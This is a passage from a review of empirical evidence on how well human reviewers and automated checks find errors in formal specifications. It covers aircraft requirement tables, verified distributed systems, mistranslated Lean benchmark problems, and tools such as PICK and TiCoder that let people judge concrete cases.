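The program checked 36 tables that set a value according to the aircraft's current mode and other conditions. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, and these affected 11 of the tables. In all 17, the table failed to cover every possible case. In nine, a variable could take three values, but the table covered only two. Three more arose because a revised document divided steering into four phases instead of the original three, and nobody had updated some of the tables.

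Suppose a table for the warehouse robot states what to do when the warning lamp is on and when it is off. If the lamp can also flash to signal a fault, a reader who doesn't know about the flashing won't notice that the table is incomplete. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain the A-7 errors in the same way. Readers could see conflicting entries in the table itself, but to find a missing case they needed the list of the variable's possible values, which was elsewhere in the document or missing from it.

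Reviewers also missed conflicts when the tables were long. Three tables describing how the aircraft changes modes had 700 rows in total, and one ran to more than 14 pages. The program found 57 overlaps, though a few probably involve events that can't happen. In one case, when the Doppler radar came on at a high latitude, the tables allowed the navigation system to switch to either of two modes. To find the overlaps, the program compared 4,319 pairs of conditions, of which 1,691 needed more than a trivial check. At a minute each, these would take a person 28 hours, while the program needed about four minutes for all the tables.

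Heitmeyer and colleagues had an interest in showing that their tool worked, but one of them had been on a review team, and they write that the reviewers did very well given the volume and complexity of the material. The checks were part of the difficulty. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, where people checked similar tables by hand, the computer scientist David Parnas observed that such simple checks took too much of the reviewers' time and distracted them from harder safety questions.

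The program had no information about what the Navy wanted, so a table that gave exactly one result in every case would pass even if a result was wrong. The experiment therefore did not measure how many errors of that kind the two teams missed.

### A specification that pilots could review

TCAS II warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. In the early 1990s, its most detailed description was about 300 pages of low-level pseudocode, a simplified programming language. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, describe how they replaced the pseudocode with a state machine meant for aviation experts. A committee from industry and government adopted the state machine as the official specification.

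The researchers first wrote the conditions for moving between states in ordinary logical notation. Their reviewers, who included pilots, airline representatives and staff of the US aviation regulator, did not find it natural and asked for something else. While rewriting the formulas, the researchers discovered logical errors of their own that had not been at all obvious in the original notation. They settled on tables like this one, which is an invented example for the warehouse robot:

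| The robot waits if … | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| it is at the edge of the bay | true | true |
| the lamp is on | true | · |
| the lamp unit reports a fault | · | true |
| it is carrying a load | · | · |

The robot waits if everything in at least one column holds. A dot means that the condition doesn't matter. A formula would leave out such a condition, but here the reader sees two dots beside "carrying a load" and may ask whether a load really makes no difference. According to Leveson and colleagues, experts noticed omissions when they had to consider the dots. After a ten-minute introduction to the notation, the experts quickly found errors in the researchers' first version. The state diagrams helped them find some kinds of error, and the tables helped with others.

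This is some of the best evidence that specialists without training in logic can find faults in a formal specification. But the designers of the notation wrote the report, and it doesn't count the errors the experts found or missed. Leveson and colleagues themselves write that experiments would have to test whether a model closer to the reviewers' own way of thinking helps them find errors.

Heitmeyer and colleagues report that when other researchers ran a checking tool over large parts of the TCAS II specification, it found errors that an extensive manual review by experts had missed. *Deterministic transitions*, a slide from a talk, gives an example of an inconsistency in an earlier version of the specification. TCAS II has a sensitivity level that sets the size of the protected airspace around the aircraft. Under identical conditions, the specification allowed a move from level 4 to either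 level 2, which reduces protection, or level 5, which increases it. The two moves were defined separately in a document several hundred pages long. Someone who knows aviation might find each definition reasonable and notice the conflict only by comparing them.

The project also resembled summarising a trained model, because the specification had to match systems already in use. Leveson and colleagues built a simple model and then had to complicate it to reproduce errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode. The pseudocode contained the basic information but not the intent, so they couldn't always tell whether a rule was required or just a result of how the software had been programmed. An expert who objected to an odd rule might therefore have found either a new mistake in the specification or an old mistake that it had reproduced correctly.

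### Programs with proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to see what errors remain after a proof. Each program keeps copies of data on several computers and has a computer-checked proof. The researchers read the code and documentation, ran tests, and found 16 bugs, which they reported to the developers.

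| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| the specification | 2 |
| the tools that check the proof | 3 |
| the code that connects the proved part to networks and disks | 11 |
| the protocols that the proofs cover | 0 |

The last row is good evidence that the proofs worked, because ordinary programs of this kind have many protocol errors and the researchers searched specifically for them for more than eight months.

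Both faults in the specifications made them too loose. Chapar's fault was in an example where one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The test for this ran only if the post contained "Uploaded", and it could never fail because it then checked that the post was not empty instead of checking the photo.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a bank that receives the same "add $100" message twice should add the money only once. The program did guard against duplicates, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off.

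IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because most applications that use such a system expect the guarantee. They also admit that they did not notice the gap at first, even though they were specialists looking for errors. They initially read the specification as if it included the guarantee, much as a reader might supply a missing "only" in a company rule.

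The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Fonseca and colleagues note that the specifications, connecting code and supporting tools typically amounted to only a few hundred lines. All but one or two of the bugs arose there. One person could read those lines in full, but would also need to know how networks and disks fail in order to find the bugs.

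### Mathematical problems that changed in translation

The largest collections of reviewed formal statements come from mathematics. To test AI systems that write proofs, researchers have translated thousands of problems from English into Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English problem. Some familiar expressions also mean something unexpected in Lean:

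| Expression | Value in ordinary mathematics | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, with natural numbers | −1, which is not a natural number | 0 |
| 2 ÷ 0 | undefined | 0 |
| √−1, with real numbers | undefined | 0 |

The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is false in Lean. When a is 2 and b is 3, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so the left side is 3 instead of 2. A reader who knows mathematics better than Lean would probably approve the statement because it looks trivially true.

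miniF2F, a widely used collection from 2021, contains 488 problems, many from competitions. After several groups had corrected individual statements, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every formal statement with its English version in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, for reasons such as missing brackets.

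Some differences may have been deliberate, such as formal statements that include the answer the English problem asks for, which makes the task easier. The 169 problems that Ospanov and colleagues class as simplified, 81 of them excessively, are more worrying. These had lost part of the goal, for example, or gained a helpful assumption. One AI system, Goedel-V2, proved 31 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in one half of the collection, but 19 after the researchers restored the intended problems.

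Such errors could survive for years because most users never had a reason to look at them. An impossible problem just seemed hard when an AI system failed on it, and a system that solved a simplified problem seemed good. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an error in the formal version of an unsolved problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online database. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof.

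Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them for expressions like those in the table above. A warning doesn't always mean there is an error, and the same problem can appear in several variants. But a computer could confirm a fault, such as a statement with a counterexample, for 398 of the warnings. More than half of those 398 were in one collection, ProverBench, where the checks flagged 199 uses of axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so using one is often a fault in how the test was set up rather than in the translation.

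The checks confirmed eight faults among the 488 problems in each of the two corrected versions that Ospanov and colleagues had released as fully verified, far fewer than in the original. But the checks also reported counterexamples for three problems in each version, which is hard to reconcile with Ospanov and colleagues' statement that they supply a proof for every problem. The two teams may have used different copies. A problem can also have a proof and still be faulty if its assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a problem is easy to prove, but the proof establishes nothing useful. An earlier problem in another collection, CombiBench, had this fault. It required that no number smaller than N have a certain property, but zero always had that property under the definition used.

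### Rules that stop being right

A correct rule can also become wrong after people have approved it. In 2016, Adam Wright and his colleagues described four malfunctions in the rules that a Boston hospital used to alert its doctors. One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The drug's code changed in another computer system, but the rule still looked for the old code, so the reminder stopped appearing. A specialist who reread the rule would have found the medicine correct and missed the fault unless they knew that the code no longer meant amiodarone.

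The other malfunctions had different causes. Someone accidentally edited a rule about testing children for lead, a software upgrade set off many false alerts, and a fault in an outside drug database led a rule to suggest drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one. Wright and his colleagues also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two thirds had them at least once a year. People with such problems may have been more likely to reply, but the survey still suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual, and that a rule can stop working correctly after review even if nobody changes its text. Missing alerts are especially hard to notice because the doctor sees nothing.

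There is less evidence from law. Denis Merigoux and his colleagues designed Catala, a programming language in which each piece of code sits beside the passage of law it implements. When they used it to write out the rules for French family benefits, they found an error in the government's program. Lawyers and programmers work through the text together in this method, so the result supports involving lawyers while the code is being written, but it doesn't show how many errors a lawyer would catch in a finished translation.

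### What share of the errors did the reviewers catch?

Errors found after review show that reviewers missed something, but calculating their hit rate also requires a count of the errors they caught. The two A-7 teams missed at least 17 gaps in coverage. Their hit rate for such gaps was at most 50% if they had already corrected 17 others, and at most 90% if they had corrected 153. Heitmeyer and colleagues don't report how many the teams corrected. In a separate paper, Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues write that inspection "can detect many specification errors", but "many" could describe either 17 or 153. The same problem affects the evidence on TCAS II and the verified programs. Fonseca and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how many bugs their own search missed.

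A second review of Lean statements comes closer to measuring how often experts catch errors. For *ReForm* (2025), experts in mathematics and Lean judged whether statements from miniF2F and another collection matched the original problems. Two experts judged each statement independently, and a third, senior expert settled disagreements. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a new check of 300 of these statements, 150 that the experts had approved and 150 that they had rejected. The new check upheld all the rejections but overturned 56 of the approvals.

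In this sample, the experts caught 150 of 206 wrong statements, or 73%. That figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of approvals and rejections. If experts approve twice as many statements as they reject, and the same share of approvals is wrong, they miss about 75 errors for every 100 they catch, and the share caught falls to 57%.

These percentages may overstate the experts' errors. Zhao and colleagues applied a single criterion to every statement, and some of the 56 reversals may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. They also had a stake in the outcome, because their paper presents an AI system for finding such errors, and the system's lead over a simpler AI judge grew from 5 to 14 percentage points under the new labels. Even if only half of the reversals corrected oversights, almost a fifth of the statements that had passed this careful procedure were wrong.

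An organisation can also estimate its reviewers' misses without waiting for errors to surface, by using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Two people review the same specification separately and record every error they find:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

If reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The formula assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But reviewers often share misconceptions, as most readers of "once R becomes satisfied" did. Errors that both are likely to overlook seldom appear on either list, so more than five probably remain.

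## Do examples, explanations and structured questions help reviewers?

Reviewers who misread a formula in the same way may still judge a concrete case correctly. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for a regular expression that checks dates written as day, month and year. It returned this:

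`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

The first group allows the numbers 01 to 12 and the second allows 01 to 31, so the expression puts the month first. Someone who knows the notation could easily overlook this, but anyone who learns that the expression rejects 22-04-2012 will see that something is wrong. The researchers built PICK, a program that finds such cases and presents them to people as questions.

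### How PICK works

The user describes in English what they want, and the program then takes these steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. The program looks for cases on which the candidates disagree and shows the user two at a time.
3. The user accepts each case, rejects it or answers "unsure".
4. An accepted case gives an upvote to every candidate that allows it and a downvote to every candidate that forbids it. A rejected case gives a downvote to every candidate that allows it.
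5. A candidate with two downvotes drops out. The program returns to step 2 until it has one candidate with enough upvotes, or none.

If L(A) is the set of cases that candidate A allows, the program finds disagreements between A and B by looking in two sets:

L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A)

The first set contains the cases that A allows and B forbids, and the second contains the reverse.

In one run, the user wants an expression for Unix file paths and the model offers four candidates, R1 to R4.

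| Round | Path | User's answer | Allowed by | Downvotes so far (R1, R2, R3, R4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | `../a/` | accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | `/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | `//` | reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

R3 drops out in the first round, and R2 and R1 in the second. R4 remains, and the user has not had to read any of the expressions.

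The last answer isn't obvious, because Linux treats `//` as another way of writing the top-level directory. If the user had accepted `//`, R1 and R4 would have had one downvote each, and the program would have asked about more paths. PICK finds the formula that fits the user's answers, so it can't help users who are wrong about what they want.

Sometimes every candidate is eliminated, either because the model never wrote a suitable formula or because the user made a mistake or gave conflicting answers. The user can then reword the description, and the program applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. In trial runs, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated all of them, so the researchers raised the threshold to two downvotes.

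### Reading formulas compared with judging cases

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people recruited online who had programming experience. One group read four candidates and either chose one, said none was right, or said they were unsure. The other two groups judged cases, one with the candidates on the screen and one without. Each group had 50 people. The first four problems below used regular expressions. The last three were about access-control policies and had a separate set of participants.

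| Problem | Read the candidates | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Across the seven problems, readers averaged 42%, compared with 64% and 69% for the two groups that judged cases. Both groups did significantly better than the readers on the words, dates and accounting documents. Only one group did on the times and on the grades, and neither did on the other two problems.

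In the first problem, words had to have a b in every even position. Readers scored about as well as someone guessing among the four expressions and "none". The most common mistake, made by 19 of the 50, was to choose `((a|b)b)+`, which allows only words with an even number of letters and so wrongly rejects "aba".

All the candidate expressions for dates were wrong, so the correct response was to reject them all. But 19 readers chose one that groups the months correctly and gives the groups the wrong lengths. It allows 31 days in April, June, September and November but only 30 in January and the other long months. It therefore accepts 04/31/2026, which a reader can recognize as an invalid date without knowing regular expressions. None of the 13 readers who said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions got both this problem and the first one right.

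The gain on dates may be partly due to people rejecting more readily. In the access-control study, one policy was always correct, yet people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as readers to end up with no policy. Prasad and colleagues noticed this after the fact and did not test whether it was significant. They consider ending up with no policy a safer way to fail, because the user knows something has gone wrong. A reader who picks a policy that is nearly right may discover the error only after it has been in use for some time.

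An access-control policy states who may do what to which resource. A case is a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade an assignment a student has submitted. Readers of a policy can easily forget that a teaching assistant may also be a student. The researchers made three wrong versions of each policy, one that allowed too much, one that allowed too little, and one that did both. These policies were short enough to read in full, but real ones can cover hundreds of roles, so the advantage of judging single requests may be larger in practice.

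Hiding the candidates made no significant difference. In each of the two regular-expression groups that judged cases, 44 of the 50 people thought seeing the candidates was or would be useful. The researchers don't report how long people took, because participants working at home might have been doing something else at the same time. The experiments therefore can't show how much longer people took to give the better answers.

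### Novices and temporal logic

The third experiment used LTL and the panel of coloured lights from the two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues. The candidates were right and wrong formulas written by trained participants in those studies. The 50 new participants did not have to know any LTL, because they never saw the formulas and only judged traces, which the program drew as sequences of lights.

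One task was to express that red is on in exactly one state. The candidates included `F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))`, which several trained people had written by mistake. To vote against it, a novice only had to reject a trace in which the red light comes on twice.

Over three tasks, the novices ended with the right formula in 56% of cases. Trained participants in the earlier studies were right 43% and 44% of the time on the same tasks, but they had to write a formula from scratch, whereas the novices always had a right formula among the candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show that judging traces is better than reading formulas. The novices' lead was also significant only on the task about exactly one state. Still, the experiment shows that people who can't read a temporal logic can often select the right formula in it.

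Participants who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 judgements when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine.

### What the method needs

PICK can reveal an error only if the candidates disagree about it. Suppose all four candidates for the warehouse robot lack the "always" in front of the safety condition. All four then allow the run in which the robot meets a forklift at time 8, so the program would show that run only by chance. Prasad and colleagues suggest making extra candidates from known misconceptions, and one of these could include the "always". But this would not help with a condition nobody has thought of, such as what the robot should do when the lamp's bulb has failed.

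The program must also be able to compute the differences. It can do this for regular expressions, LTL, and access-control policies with a limited number of people and resources. For SQL database queries, no algorithm can always tell whether one query's results include another's.

Finally, the cases have to be small enough for reviewers to judge. An access request stays short even when the policy is long, and traces of two or three states can often distinguish long LTL formulas. But a database query may return thousands of rows, and a user might have to check them against the original tables.

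*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a program meant to make the cases smaller and fewer. It splits a requirement into fragments and shows short traces for one fragment at a time. For an aircraft's autopilot, it distinguishes "upon limit", which applies when a sensor first exceeds its limit, from "whenever limit", which applies each time the sensor is over it. Most readers of "once R becomes satisfied" missed a similar difference.

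ARTEMIS also picks traces that divide the remaining candidates roughly in half, so four answers can be enough to choose among 16 candidates. An earlier method could need 15. But a single wrong answer can then discard the right formula. If a person judges each trace correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of four correct answers is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. PICK's second downvote gives some protection against these errors but requires more questions.

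An overseer's task also differs from the one in these experiments, because choosing a better formula won't change the trained model. A reviewer could instead use PICK to choose a specification of what people want, and a computer could then compare the summary with that specification. The experiments support the first step, though about a third of participants still ended with a wrong answer.

### Tests as questions to the user

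A similar method can help people choose between pieces of ordinary code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied TiCoder in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. This program asks the user about the result a function should give for a particular input, then discards code that conflicts with the answer. Fifteen programmers did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task was to find the one correct function among five that a language model might offer.

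| Assistant | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| showed all five functions | 40% |
| first asked whether two tests should pass or fail | 84% |
| first asked for the right result of the same two tests | 64% |

Only the pass-or-fail version was significantly better than showing all five functions. People also reported less mental effort with that version and took no longer. The researchers chose tests that each eliminated one or two faulty functions, so the study doesn't show how well people do when the tests are less revealing. *Intent Formalization* later described all 15 participants as professional developers, but nine worked or studied at universities.

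People did better when they only had to judge a result, and one question may show why. It concerned a function that returns the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right result for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the result answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might have accepted 3 if the program had proposed it. Agreement with a proposed result is therefore weak evidence that a person would have noticed a wrong one.

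In TiCoder, a wrong answer eliminates every correct function, so the user then sees only faulty ones. The researchers therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

In the second robot experiment, by contrast, drawing runs did not make people significantly more accurate. Participants had to think of their own runs, and many drew ones that revealed nothing about the fault. PICK and TiCoder choose cases on which the alternatives differ, and the user only has to recognise which outcome is right. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same task.

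### Explanations written by language models

A program could instead leave the formula as it is and explain it in English. Such comments did not help the Python programmers overall, but explanations of LTL are meant for people who can't read the notation.

Halili and colleagues used their classroom study to improve their instructions to the language model, then assessed the quality of the new explanations. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, which studies how students use such explanations while translating formulas into English. Translating a formula is again a smaller task than checking whether it matches what someone wants.

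An explanation can be rated highly without helping people. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether people learn more from a machine's symbolic knowledge when a language model explains it. The explanations got higher ratings for quality but gave people no advantage over working things out for themselves. The experiment was about learning a task, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing.

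Explanations may also hide an error in the formula. If a model omits the "always" from the robot's safety condition, it may still explain the formula by its intended meaning, "the robot is never in the bay with a moving forklift". The reviewer would then approve a correct sentence next to a wrong formula. Newcomb and Ochoa had their models link each part of a formula to a part of the original requirement, which might make an omission easier to spot. They also discuss ltl2timeline, a separate program that draws the formula as a timeline. It works from the formula itself, so the drawing can't hide the missing "always" in this way.

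### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

Engineers often use a model checker, a program that searches a design for runs that break a specification and prints any it finds as a long list of states and values. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tested a method for explaining these printouts to engineers. The 13 participants all worked at the car supplier Bosch and had some experience of formal methods.

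The engineers looked for inconsistencies between the guarantees of a whole system and those of its parts. They first worked on an airbag system using the model checker's own output. For a second, more complicated power-steering system, they had an explanation that named the conflicting guarantees and marked the state where things went wrong. For example, it showed that a variable was "Passive" in the third state when it should have been "Master".

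| Engineers who correctly identified … | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| both inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| all the inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| the reason for the inconsistency | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| a way to fix it | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The explanation listed the inconsistent components and specifications, so the first two rows mostly show that the engineers could find this information on the page. Identifying the reason and the fix required more understanding, and more engineers got those right too.

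The study had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. But the second system was harder, and the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent part of the raw output to make it easier to read, both of which would have made the explanation look less helpful. The results are encouraging, but a study of 13 people with this design can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

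The engineers' opinions of the explanation were more favourable than their results with it. Twelve found it easy to understand, compared with six for the raw output, and all 13 agreed that it made them more confident. Yet four did not find a correct fix. Nine said whether they would use the method in their own projects, and only four of those were positive. Most said that it did not suit their current tools and processes.

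In both tasks, the model checker had already found the fault, and the engineers only had to understand it. An explained counterexample can therefore help a reviewer whose specification conflicts with the system or with another specification. If a specification is simply too loose, the model checker produces no counterexample to explain.

### Reviews that make people use the document

Structured reviews need no new software. In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), David Parnas and David Weiss argued that ordinary reviews fail because reviewers receive many documents and can get through the meeting without reading them closely. They proposed that designers ask questions that reviewers can answer only by using the document. A reviewer might write a short piece of code that relies on the design, or state which assumption guarantees that a certain function will work. Each reviewer also gets the part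 that suits their expertise.

In a conventional review, someone checking the warehouse robot's rules would be asked "Are the safety rules complete?", which a tired reviewer can answer with "yes". In an active review, they might be asked "The robot is at the edge of the bay and the lamp has failed. Which rule applies, and what does the robot do?" To answer, the reviewer has to work through the rule list, and may discover that the robot drives on. But whoever writes the question has to think of the failed lamp first. Parnas and Weiss used active reviews on the design of the A-7's flight software and reported good experience with them, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

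Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili made such a comparison for a related method in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). They had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, look for faults in two requirements documents, written largely in the same kind of tables as the A-7's requirements. Some reviewers had no particular method, and others used a general checklist. In the third group, each team member followed a different scenario, a set of instructions for finding one class of faults, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

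The reviewers with scenarios found more faults than either of the other groups. They were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding others. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with no method. Team meetings did not increase the number of faults found, because the new faults noticed at meetings were offset by faults that people had found alone and then failed to report.

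Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Porter and Votta (1998) again found an advantage for scenarios when they tested professional developers, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) found none among Italian students. Scenarios may help reviewers find known kinds of faults, but the benefit seems to depend on how well they are written and who uses them.

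## Which errors can be found without a human reader?

A program can find some errors before a reviewer starts reading, which leaves the reviewer more time for the rest. The errors it can find depend on what it compares the summary with.

| Compare the summary with | Example of an error | What the program does | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | The summary has the robot drive on when the lamp is lit, but the robot waits. | runs both on the same inputs | what happens on inputs it did not try |
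| itself | Two rules require different actions in the same case. | searches for contradictions, gaps and conditions that never apply | whether a consistent rule is the right one |
| what people want | The safety condition lacks its "always". | looks for suspicious cases, or compares separately written versions | which behaviour people want |

### Comparing the summary with the model

The simplest test of fidelity is to run the summary and the model on the same random inputs and count disagreements. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal no disagreement is

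(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 3,000 inputs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the summary and the model disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs.

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high for a robot. Over 1,000 deliveries of 20 steps each, it allows 20 steps in which the robot does something the summary rules out, and any of them could be a collision. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million inputs. The inputs also have to be independent, and steps from the same delivery resemble one another, so 3,000 steps from 150 deliveries are weaker evidence than one step from each of 3,000 deliveries.

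The bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. If the inputs come from logs in which the warning lamp always worked, testing more of them won't reveal what the robot does when the bulb fails. It helps to sample important cases separately. For example, 3,000 inputs with the lamp lit give a bound of 0.1% for those cases alone, however rare they are in normal use. But someone has to think of the case first. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a fault like the one in Java's DTLS server, which took a particular sequence of eight messages to trigger.

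When there are few enough inputs, a program can try them all. If the warehouse robot's action depends only on which of 21 cells it is in, whether the lamp is lit and whether it is carrying a load, there are 84 cases. Trying every input is impossible if the robot uses a camera, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images even at 100 by 100 pixels in black and white.

A program can also explore every state that a small system can reach. The documentation of *Formal*, a tool for checking code with Lean, uses the puzzle of measuring four litres with a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. The tool explores sequences of up to ten actions and finds 16 states, and no jug is overfilled in any of them. These are the only reachable states, so the result holds for longer sequences too. In a larger system, the same search could miss a fault that appears only after the eleventh action.

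### Checking the summary against itself

A program can find contradictions without any information about the model or its owners. It uses a solver to search for a run that satisfies every condition, and if none exists, the specification contradicts itself. The program that checked the A-7's tables found gaps and overlaps similarly, by going through the possible cases.

Other specifications are trivial to satisfy. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey give two extreme examples in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions. A specification with the precondition "false" applies to no input, and one with the postcondition "true" accepts every output, so every program meets them.

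Realistic cases are harder to see. Suppose the robot's specification includes the rule `G(lampFault → wait)`, and a computer proves that the robot obeys it. The proof may succeed only because the lamp never fails in the world model. A program can test for this by replacing the second half of the rule with something impossible:

`G(lampFault → false)`

If the robot satisfies this version too, `lampFault` is never true in the world model, so the original proof provides no evidence about broken lamps. The reviewer then learns that the world model leaves out bulb failures, which would be difficult to notice by reading the model. But the test works only if someone has written a rule about lamp faults.

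### Testing whether a specification is too weak

A specification can pass all these checks and still allow wrong results. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, look for this fault with examples. A language model writes a specification in Lean and about ten examples, each consisting of an input and the right output. A program then checks three things for each example:

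1. The precondition allows the input.
2. The postcondition accepts the right output.
3. The postcondition rejects every other output.

The program can't try every other output, so it tries random ones and small variations on the right one. It might change "true" to "false", add a little to a number or delete an item from a list. This is a form of property-based testing, in which a program tests a general claim by generating cases and looking for a counterexample.

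One task was to decide whether a list is a rotation of an increasing list, as 3, 4, 1, 2 is. A draft postcondition required that if the result is "true", the list has this property. For the list 1, 2, 3 the right result is "true", but the program found that the postcondition also accepted "false", because it required nothing when the result was "false". A function that always returned "false" would have passed. The postcondition needed "if and only if" instead of "if". The parental-leave rule without its "only" has the same fault.

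Feng and colleagues also applied the checks to VERINA and CLEVER, two published benchmarks for AI systems. They found problems in 16 of VERINA's 189 hand-curated specifications and 18 problems among CLEVER's 161. Of these 34 problems, 28 were specifications that were too weak. That is 8% of all the specifications, slightly less than the blog post's figure of about 10%. VERINA's developers have dealt with 15 of their 16 problems, and CLEVER's have acknowledged all 18, so the problems appear to be real.

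Testing alone found 31 of the 34 errors. An AI prover found the other three by comparing VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones. Testing was also much faster, taking nine minutes on a laptop to find 13 problems in VERINA, while the prover took about eight hours.

Three newly generated specifications were too strict in unusual cases but passed every test, because none of the examples included such a case. A language model also wrote the examples, so a misreading of the task may lead to the same mistake in both the examples and the specification.

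A more serious limitation for oversight is that the third check assumes there is only one right output. The warehouse robot may take 20 steps to reach the dock or 28, and its owners would accept either. One alternative is to alter the program so that it behaves differently, then check whether it still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification may be too weak. *SpecSyn* (2026) uses such alterations to measure and improve specifications that a language model has written.

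In the robot example, a program could delete the rule about waiting for the lamp. The altered robot still starts in the corridor and reaches the dock, so it satisfies the formula that lacks "always" even when it meets a forklift on the way. A reviewer who learns that the formula holds with or without the lamp rule has good reason to recheck the formula. Other alterations, such as making the robot wait one extra step, are harmless, and a specification should accept them. Someone therefore has to choose suitable alterations and decide which of them matter. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* also notes that having to choose them is a drawback.

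### Comparing two formal versions

Another approach is to have a language model formalise the same description several times and compare the results. The obvious method is a vote, which groups the specifications by meaning and keeps the largest group. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how a vote can fail in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. The task was to find the last position in a list, counting from 0, where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none.

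Of 30 specifications, only five had the right meaning. Eight shared the same wrong meaning, which also accepts −1 when a valid position exists. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, they would accept −1 as well as the right answer, which is 1 because 0 is smaller than 6. The wrong meaning won the vote because the model kept making the same mistake. More votes would not have helped, just as more reviewers would not have helped with the phrase "once R becomes satisfied".

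Dai and colleagues try to prevent repeated mistakes by making the model express the task in two different ways:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both can express every draft, but the same draft has a different structure in each.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language, working from the English description.
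4. A solver compares them, and the program accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one in the other language.

One language might build "if p then q" from two blocks, "if p then …" and q, while the other uses separate blocks for p, q and "if … then". The model can't translate between them by swapping symbols, so it has to work out the structure again.

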